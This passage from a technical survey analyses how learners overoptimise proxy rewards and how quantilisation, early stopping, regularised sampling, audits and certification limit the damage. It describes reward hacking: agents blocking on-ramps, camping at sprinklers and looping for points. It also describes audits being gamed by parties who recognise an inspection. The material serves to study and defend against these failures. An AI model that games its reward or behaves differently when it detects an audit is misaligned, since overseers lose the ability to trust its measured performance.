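Many corrections to the proxy would fit the same comparisons. If a person prefers the reference run, the learner could raise that run's reward or lower the other's. The method is biased towards lowering, on the assumption that proxies mostly fail by overrating something. It also keeps the correction close to zero for runs that the proxy already ranked correctly. Both biases fade over time in case the assumption is wrong.

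A version of the method has regret of order $\sqrt T$. The proof assumes that

- the numbers of states and actions are finite,
- a run's total true reward is a weighted sum of d known features,
- the designers know limits on the size of the features and weights,
- a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the runs' total true rewards.

This version also has to explore more widely when comparisons with the reference policy would reveal too little. If the learner knows how actions lead from state to state, the bound is

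$$\tilde O\left(C_1\left(\kappa\sqrt\lambda\,W+\kappa\sqrt d+LW\sqrt d\right)\sqrt{Td}\right)$$

where L and W limit the features and weights, λ is a regularisation constant, and $C_1 \ge 1$ sets how readily the learner uses the reference policy. The factor κ reflects how little a comparison reveals when one run is clearly better, since the person then almost always gives the same answer. If LW is 10, κ is about 22,000.

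T here counts rounds of comparison, so this isn't a guarantee for occasional audits either. Apart from the factor $C_1$, the bound matches one that Pacchiano and colleagues (2023) proved for learning the reward from comparisons alone, so it doesn't show that starting from a proxy helps.

The evidence that repair saves comparisons comes from experiments in four simulated environments.

| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | What a policy trained on it does |
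|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Ignores the political cost | Keeps strict rules when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Favours low treatment costs | Sacrifices the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them all look watered |

The repaired reward led to a better policy than the reference in each environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, within the number of comparisons they allowed. In every task except traffic, it was significantly better than each alternative at some point in training. The results average only three runs per method. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the patient's true outcomes worse.

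The experiments leave out the wider exploration, which is impractical in large environments, so the $\sqrt T$ bound doesn't cover them. A separate theorem covers this simpler version and guarantees that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference. But the theorem assumes error-free comparisons based on how far each run falls short of optimal play, whereas the simulated people in the experiments compared total rewards and sometimes made mistakes.

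### Checking one state from another

All these methods need some observations that are right on average. In an ordinary bandit, the learner finds out an arm's reward only by playing that arm, so it has no other evidence that could reveal an inflated measurement. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state receives evidence about another state's reward. Their examples include a supervisor who evaluates situations the agent isn't in, and stories that describe the consequences of actions. The robot whose reward sensor fails in the shower could ask about the shower while it is in the kitchen.

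Suppose there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state corrupts the observations the agent makes there. From each state, the agent sees a reward of 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. These rewards must be correct, because both states would have to be corrupt for them to be wrong, and at most one is. An agent that sees only the reward of its current state would also see 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, but it couldn't rule out that both true rewards are 0 or that both are 1.

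Two observers are enough here only because they agree. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can be sure of a state's reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, because a majority of them must be right. If this holds for every state and the agent can reach any state from any other, it learns all the true rewards in finite expected time, and an agent that maximises expected true reward has sublinear regret.

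The agent in the proof wanders at random. For an environment with ten states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states, the proof's time limit is about 21 billion steps. An agent that explored more sensibly would presumably be much faster.

### Biased and gameable audits

The majority vote fails if the same fault affects every observer. Everitt and colleagues note that their impossibility result still applies to decoupled feedback, because an agent can't distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. They consider their assumption plausible for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is, but less suitable for human misjudgements, which may depend on what the person is judging.

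A biased audit is another proxy, so the earlier results for fixed errors apply to it. Errors of up to b in either direction can shrink the audited gap from Δ to Δ − 2b. With Δ = 0.1 and b = 0.03, the number of audits needed per headline rises from 300 to about 1,870. If b is 0.05 or more, no number of audits is enough in the worst case.

Surveys can easily have errors of this size. Suppose a teasing headline satisfies 40% of its readers and a plain one 48%, but half of the teaser's dissatisfied readers leave the site before the survey appears. Then 57% of the teaser's remaining readers are satisfied, so the survey ranks the teaser first, and collecting more answers makes the site more confident in this wrong ranking.

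Rare audits are also easy to falsify. With 300 audits of each headline and a gap of 0.1, changing 30 answers about the worse headline from dissatisfied to satisfied closes the gap, however many visitors the site has. If the site recorded the true satisfaction of a million visitors, split evenly between the headlines, closing the gap would take 50,000 false answers.

Sellers who can recognise an audit may not need to falsify anything. A restaurant that spots the inspector can serve a better meal than usual, and the audit then accurately measures a meal that ordinary customers don't get. Lee and Kosorok's correction requires the learner's decision to audit to be unrelated to the outcome, given what the learner has already seen. Choosing audits at random after the service is complete would satisfy this condition. Random selection doesn't help when the learner has influenced the auditor, as with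 Bob, who rates conspiracy theories highly once he believes them.

Designers who distrust their cheap audits can treat them as part of the surrogate and make a smaller number of careful ones. Lee and Kosorok's guarantee then applies with B equal to the number of careful audits. For two headlines, two policies and a million visitors, 10,000 trustworthy surveys give a bound of about 13,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the site can trust only 100 careful interviews, the bound is about 119,000, which is more than it would lose by always showing a headline that is worse by 0.1.

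## Does optimising the proxy less hard protect the true reward?

When audits are too expensive or too easy to game, designers can limit how far the learner pursues the proxy. These methods all start from existing behaviour whose true results the designers know, such as the choices a site's editors have made for years. The learner may change that behaviour to score better on the proxy, but must stay close to the original.

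### Choosing at random from the top fraction

A quantiliser picks at random among the options that look good, instead of taking the one that looks best. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Taylor (2016). The designers supply a base distribution P over the options. The quantiliser ranks the options by proxy reward, keeps the top options that together make up a fraction q of the probability under P, and picks one of them with probability proportional to P.

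An option that survives the cut becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all others get probability zero. If Q is the new distribution, then $Q(a) \le P(a)/q$ for every option a. Let h(a) be the harm that option a causes, which is zero or more. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,h(a)$$

so expected harm is at most 1/q times the base's. If the base does harm in 0.1% of cases and q is 0.1, the quantiliser does harm in at most 1%. The designers don't need to know which options are harmful or how the proxy overrates them.

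The earlier example of a site with 1,001 headlines, where a faulty headline gets the most clicks, shows the effect of q. The base picks headlines at random.

| Headlines in the draw | Chance of the faulty one | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,001 | 0.1% | 0.500 |
| Top 100 | 1% | 0.585 |
| Top 10 | 10% | 0.544 |
| Top 1 | 100% | 0.050 |

Drawing from the top 100 yields about 0.015 fewer satisfied readers per visitor than the best headline. Full optimisation loses far more, 0.55 per visitor, but this smaller loss never shrinks, so regret still grows linearly.

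The bound guarantees nothing once the base's harm rate reaches q. If a tenth of the base's choices are harmful, a quantiliser with a q of 0.1 may choose only harmful actions. The bound gives some protection against strategic arms, because a seller who inflates its ratings can multiply its share of the showings by at most 1/q. However, it doesn't prevent a seller from increasing its share of the base itself by listing the same bad product under fifty names.

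### A regret bound for quantilisation

In the corrupt reward model, agents that maximise expected reward can lose 0.99 per round when the observed reward is false in two of 100 states. Under the same assumptions, Everitt and colleagues prove a much better bound for a quantiliser, an agent that visits every state, picks one at random among those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

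Suppose at most c of n states are corrupt. The assumption that high rewards are plentiful means that at least (1 − δ)n states pass the threshold. In the worst case c of these are corrupt and worth nothing, while the rest are worth δ. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{c}{(1-\delta)\,n}\right)$$

This is highest when δ is $1 - \sqrt{c/n}$, and the long-run regret per round is then at most $1 - (1 - \sqrt{c/n})^2$. This limit is about 0.26 when two states out of 100 are corrupt, and about 0.06 when one in a thousand is.

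Randomness helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximiser prefers. Everitt and colleagues note that randomness would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were placed at random. The kind of randomness also matters. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to a faulty state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while the last leads to a good state with a reward just below 1. An epsilon-greedy agent spends nearly all its time in the faulty state, since most of its random actions also lead there. A quantiliser chooses at random between the two states, so it reaches the good one half the time.

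They also tested quantilisers on the small grid where Q-learning averaged a true reward of at most 0.03. The grid had 25 tiles, with goal tiles worth 0.9 and empty tiles worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Results varied widely between runs, because the agent settles on one tile and that tile is either a goal or the faulty one. All three thresholds allow the same tiles, so an agent that chooses among them with equal probability should earn an average of about 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these values. With one goal, the results for the higher thresholds are too low to be explained by chance, so the simulated agent apparently didn't choose with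 equal probability. The regret bound doesn't apply to any of these grids, because most tiles have a low reward.

A quantiliser gives up more proxy reward in some tasks than in others. In a boat-racing game, one trained agent lost every race because it circled a lagoon hitting the same targets. It scored only about 20% more than a winning run. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantiliser could give up that 20% and choose among many winning policies. Their general quantiliser, for tasks where an agent can't just stay in one state, must estimate the value of every policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

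### Stopping before the true reward falls

Training usually raises the proxy reward gradually, and the true reward often rises before it falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation.

The analysis represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later rounds counting for less. In a bandit, this is the share of rounds each arm gets. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much the two rewards disagree.

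The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, because no share can fall below zero. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, a learner that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually some arm's share reaches zero and the learner hits a face. It then moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

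Suppose a site has three headlines. A teaser gets clicks from 90% of visitors and satisfies 50%. A good headline gets 80% on both measures, and a dull one gets 10% on both. The learner starts by showing each headline equally often, then adjusts these shares in the direction that increases the click rate fastest.

| Stage | Teaser | Good | Dull | Click rate | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
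| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Dull headline's share reaches zero | 53% | 47% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Proxy fully optimised | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |

At first the learner mostly moves away from the dull headline, which scores badly on both measures. Once the learner has stopped using that headline, it can gain clicks only by replacing the good headline with the teaser.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this pattern is in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to create proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail this way.

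Their remedy is to stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the proxy's steepest possible slope and θ is an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. When the slope is this low, at least one reward function within the angle θ would fall if the learner continued. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.) If the slope never increases along the path, this stopping point has the highest guaranteed true reward of any point on it.

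In the example, the steepest slope is about 0.62, and the slope along the face is only 0.07. The actual angle is about 32 degrees, but any θ above 7 degrees makes the learner stop when it reaches the face. It ends with a satisfaction of 0.64, which is better than the 0.50 from full optimisation but well below the 0.80 of the good headline.

If the designers set the angle θ too low, the learner can lose as much true reward as it would without the rule, whereas setting it too high only makes the learner stop too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, so the method still needs some audits. For the 1,001 headlines, θ is about 26 degrees. A learner that starts with equal shares and knows this angle stops at a satisfaction of about 0.56, close to the highest value on its path.

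In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but its average losses were large, ranging from 10% to 44% depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

### Picking the best of many answers

Many language-model systems optimise a proxy without any further training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A larger n means harder optimisation. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of optimising language models against learned reward models, using another reward model to stand in for the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues report that the true score followed a Goodhart curve, which was gentler for larger reward models and for those trained on more data. Researchers have since studied how fast the damage grows and whether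 another way of selecting answers can prevent it.

Best-of-n is closely related to quantilisation. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n samples, so the answer's probability is at most n times its probability under the base model. Best-of-10 therefore has the same worst-case bound on harm as a quantiliser with a q of 0.1, and the bound weakens as n grows.

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) reports a proof by Huang and colleagues (2025) that the regret of best-of-n can grow with n. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers drawn from the base model is $e$, the regret can be of order $e\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that the search finds an overrated one, as with the 1,001 headlines.

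Suppose 99% of a model's answers are worth 0.6 and get accurate scores. The other 1% are worth 0.15 but get a score of 0.65. The root-mean-square error is only 0.05.

| n | Chance of returning an overrated answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.596 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.557 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.315 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.150 |

Huang and colleagues' alternative draws answers from the base model and accepts them at random, with probabilities proportional to the weight

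$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the score of answer y. The designers choose β, and λ is the number that makes the weights average 1 under the base model. Answers that score below λ are never accepted. Above λ, an answer's weight rises only in proportion to its score, so a slightly higher score gives a limited advantage. In the example, a β of 0.05 gives the overrated answers a weight of about 2. They then make up about 2% of the output, however many samples the system draws.

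This rule maximises the score minus a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new probabilities differ from the base model's. Early stopping has the same effect in a bandit whose policy starts with equal probabilities, because the policies along the steepest path have exactly this form.

The guarantee depends on how well the base model covers the behaviour that designers want to match. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

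$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi^*$ is the policy that serves as the benchmark. If $\pi^*$ draws from the best 1% of the base model's answers, D is 100. With a well-chosen β and enough samples, regret is of order $e\sqrt D$ and doesn't grow with n. No method that relies on the same samples and scores can guarantee less than a quarter of $e\sqrt D$. For an error of 0.05 and a D of 100, that is 0.125.

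If the best answers are one in a million under the base model, $e\sqrt D$ is 50, which guarantees nothing for rewards between 0 and 1. The method is safe because it stays near answers that the base model already gives, so it isn't guaranteed to find excellent answers that the model hardly ever gives. Designers also rarely know D or e, and the best β depends on both.

### Noise that also protects privacy

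Jain and colleagues reach a similar result starting from a privacy problem. An outsider who sees enough selected answers may be able to infer whether a given person's preference data was used to train the reward model. To prevent this, their private best-of-n adds random noise to each answer's score before picking the highest.

The noise also limits overoptimisation, because an answer with a slightly inflated score no longer always wins. If σ is the scale of the noise, the regret bound contains the terms

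$$\sigma D + \frac{e^2}{\sigma} + e\sqrt D$$

Too much noise wastes the information in the scores, while too little lets their errors determine the choice. The best σ is $e/\sqrt D$, which again gives regret of order $e\sqrt D$. In one of their examples, e is 0.35, D is 2, and one person's data can change a score by at most 0.1. The best σ is then about 0.25, which means that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 2.2. This level of privacy therefore adds nothing to the regret. Even if weaker privacy were acceptable, reducing the noise further would increase the regret, because the second term would grow.

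The theorem assumes normally distributed errors, and the number of samples required grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by σ. Jain and colleagues therefore also add noise to Huang and colleagues' method, which avoids this exponential growth.

They tested these methods with two small language models, four reward models and three sets of exam questions. The table shows some results for Phi-3-Mini with 4,096 samples per question, as percentage changes in accuracy from the base model.

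| Questions | Reward model | Best-of-n | Private best-of-n | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Oasst | −5.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama | +7.6 | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| MATH (harder maths) | Llama | +10.8 | +9.1 | +10.7 |
| MMLU (maths and chemistry) | Llama | −12.7 | +1.9 | +4.7 |

Plain best-of-n did worse than the base model in four of the twelve combinations of questions and reward models, while the chi-squared method never did. Where best-of-n beat the chi-squared method, it was by less than 0.2 points. Best-of-n did best with the Llama reward model on both sets of maths questions but worst with it on MMLU, so success on one task is weak evidence that hard optimisation is safe on another. The value of β apparently varied between combinations, and designers would need some true rewards to choose it well.

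### Penalising distance from a reference policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually keep a model close to its starting point, the reference policy, by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an option's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the new policy's choices. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a bandit learner that maximises reward minus 1/η times the divergence. The ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of each option by $e^{\eta R}$, where R is the option's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

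Their learner fits a model of the rewards, adds a bonus for uncertainty and uses the same formula with the optimistic estimates. If the best model in its class is off by up to ζ, regret is of order

$$\eta\left(d\log T + \zeta^2 T\right)$$

where d measures how complex the class is, and the logarithm also includes the number of models and the allowed probability of failure. The second term is linear in T, so an error that never shrinks still causes a constant loss per round. But it contains the square of the error. With η = 10, ζ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, it is 10 before constants, whereas the bound for an unregularised learner with a proxy error of that size is 200.

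The comparison makes the regularised learner look better than it is, for two reasons. Hong and colleagues' learner observes the true reward plus zero-mean noise, and only its model is wrong. It also has to know ζ, unless another algorithm tries several values. A similar result holds for a biased proxy. If the proxy is off by at most e and the learner knows the proxy means exactly, the loss is at most $\eta e^2/2$ per round, by Hoeffding's lemma.

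The second and more important reason is that both results measure the loss against the best policy under the penalty, which itself gives up true reward to stay near the reference. The earlier pair of arms had true means of 0.7 and 0.6 and proxy means of 0.7 and 0.75. If the reference policy plays them equally often and η = 10, the regularised learner plays the worse arm 62% of the time.

| Policy, over 10,000 rounds | True reward lost |
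|---|---|
| Reference policy | 500 |
| Regularised, with this proxy | about 620 |
| Unregularised, with this proxy | 1,000 |
| Regularised, with an accurate proxy | about 270 |

The penalty moves the result towards the reference policy's, whether the proxy is right or wrong. It can't correct a reversed ranking, so in that case the designers would do better to keep the reference policy unchanged.

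A KL penalty also gives weak protection against enormous reward errors on rare options. Suppose a policy gives a 1% share to an answer that the reference model gives once in a billion times. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, so with η = 10 the penalty is 0.015. If the reward model overrates the answer by 1,000, the policy gains 10 in expected proxy reward. The policy's coverage coefficient is about 100,000, so a chi-squared penalty would discourage it far more strongly. Hong and colleagues mention heavy-tailed reward errors as a case where KL regularisation can fail. When rewards stay between 0 and 1, the penalty limits how much more likely any option can become, but with η = 10 an option can still become up to about 22,000 times more likely.

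### Reward errors that do no harm

All these methods become more cautious as the proxy error grows, but some errors don't need any caution. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the usual way of training language models with rewards. It raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average and lowers the others. In the simplest case, an output's log-odds change at the rate

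$$\text{probability of the output} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{average reward})$$

An error is usually harmless if it leaves a poor output's score below the starting average, since that output loses probability anyway. An error also has little effect if the starting policy almost never produces the output, because the first factor, the output's probability, is tiny. This second result holds only for a limited training time, and longer training requires an exponentially smaller starting probability. The protection is therefore a kind of early stopping, and it doesn't extend to a learner such as UCB, which tries every arm by design.

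Other errors speed up learning. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer worth 1 in 1% of cases, a mediocre one worth 0.5 in 50%, and a useless one worth 0 the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.26. Training at first favours the mediocre answer, because its probability times its reward above the average is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, compared with 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for the excellent answer. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, the average falls to 0.01 and training favours only the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre outputs can delay training for an arbitrarily long time, and that underrating them can prevent this.

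For the same reason, partial credit can slow training if the model produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones. Shang and colleagues also devised measures of reward-model accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak.

The proofs cover a simple type of policy, exact gradients and a single prompt. They still show why a single measure of the proxy's error, such as an angle or an average, is a poor guide to how cautious a learner should be. If the proxy's errors were large but harmless, a learner relying on that measure would stop optimising far too soon. Designers can't easily use this result to relax the limits, though, because they would have to know which outputs the proxy misjudges.

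### When the base policy goes out of date

Staying near trusted behaviour works only while that behaviour remains trustworthy. If readers' tastes change and the harm rate of the editors' choices rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, a quantiliser's limit on harm rises from 1% to 5%, and the change can't be detected from the proxy. The best headline may also become one the editors hardly ever chose. A quantiliser would then rarely show it, and a learner with a chi-squared penalty would have a large coverage coefficient.

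Regularly updating the base with the learner's own recent choices is an obvious remedy, but each update can multiply the harm by another factor of 1/q. With a q of 0.1 and an initial harm rate of 0.1%, the upper bound on the harm rate is 1% at first, 10% after one update and 100% after two. Designers therefore have to measure the base's true results again each time they update it.

The learner can also change how people respond. The harm rate of the base describes how people responded to the base. If a quantiliser shows only the most clickable tenth of the headlines for months, readers may change in ways that the editors' record doesn't cover.

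### Options certified in advance

Designers can go further and restrict the learner to options they have already certified. If every certified option has a true mean reward of at least m, any learner that chooses only from them earns an expected true reward of at least mT over T rounds. This guarantee doesn't depend on the proxy or the algorithm, so it holds even with bots, inflated ratings or a poor algorithm. The proxy affects only which certified options the learner prefers, so the expected loss per round, compared with always choosing the best certified option, is at most the difference between the highest and lowest true means in the set.

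A publisher could do this by surveying readers of each headline and certifying that the headline truly satisfies at least 55% of readers if its average satisfaction in the survey is at least 60%. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,380 honest answers per headline are enough to test 50 headlines with a 95% chance that every certificate is correct. The publisher can then run UCB on clicks among the certified headlines. If the certificates are correct and the best certified headline satisfies 65% of readers, the publisher loses at most 0.10 satisfied readers per visitor, however misleading the clicks are.

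When the proxy is good, the guarantee holds the learner back, because the learner can't use a new headline until the publisher has checked it. Certification needs evidence about each option, whereas a quantiliser needs only the harm rate of its base as a whole. Certification also has to cover how the learner will use the option. A headline that satisfies readers once may annoy them on its tenth appearance, and a writer who edits a certified headline can invalidate the certificate.

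A certificate's guarantee weakens as readers' tastes drift. If an option's true mean can fall by at most v per round, an option certified at m is guaranteed a mean of at least m − vs after s rounds. For example, if v is 0.001 percentage points, a headline certified to satisfy 55% of readers is guaranteed to satisfy only 50% after 5,000 rounds. The publisher must then survey its readers again or withdraw it.
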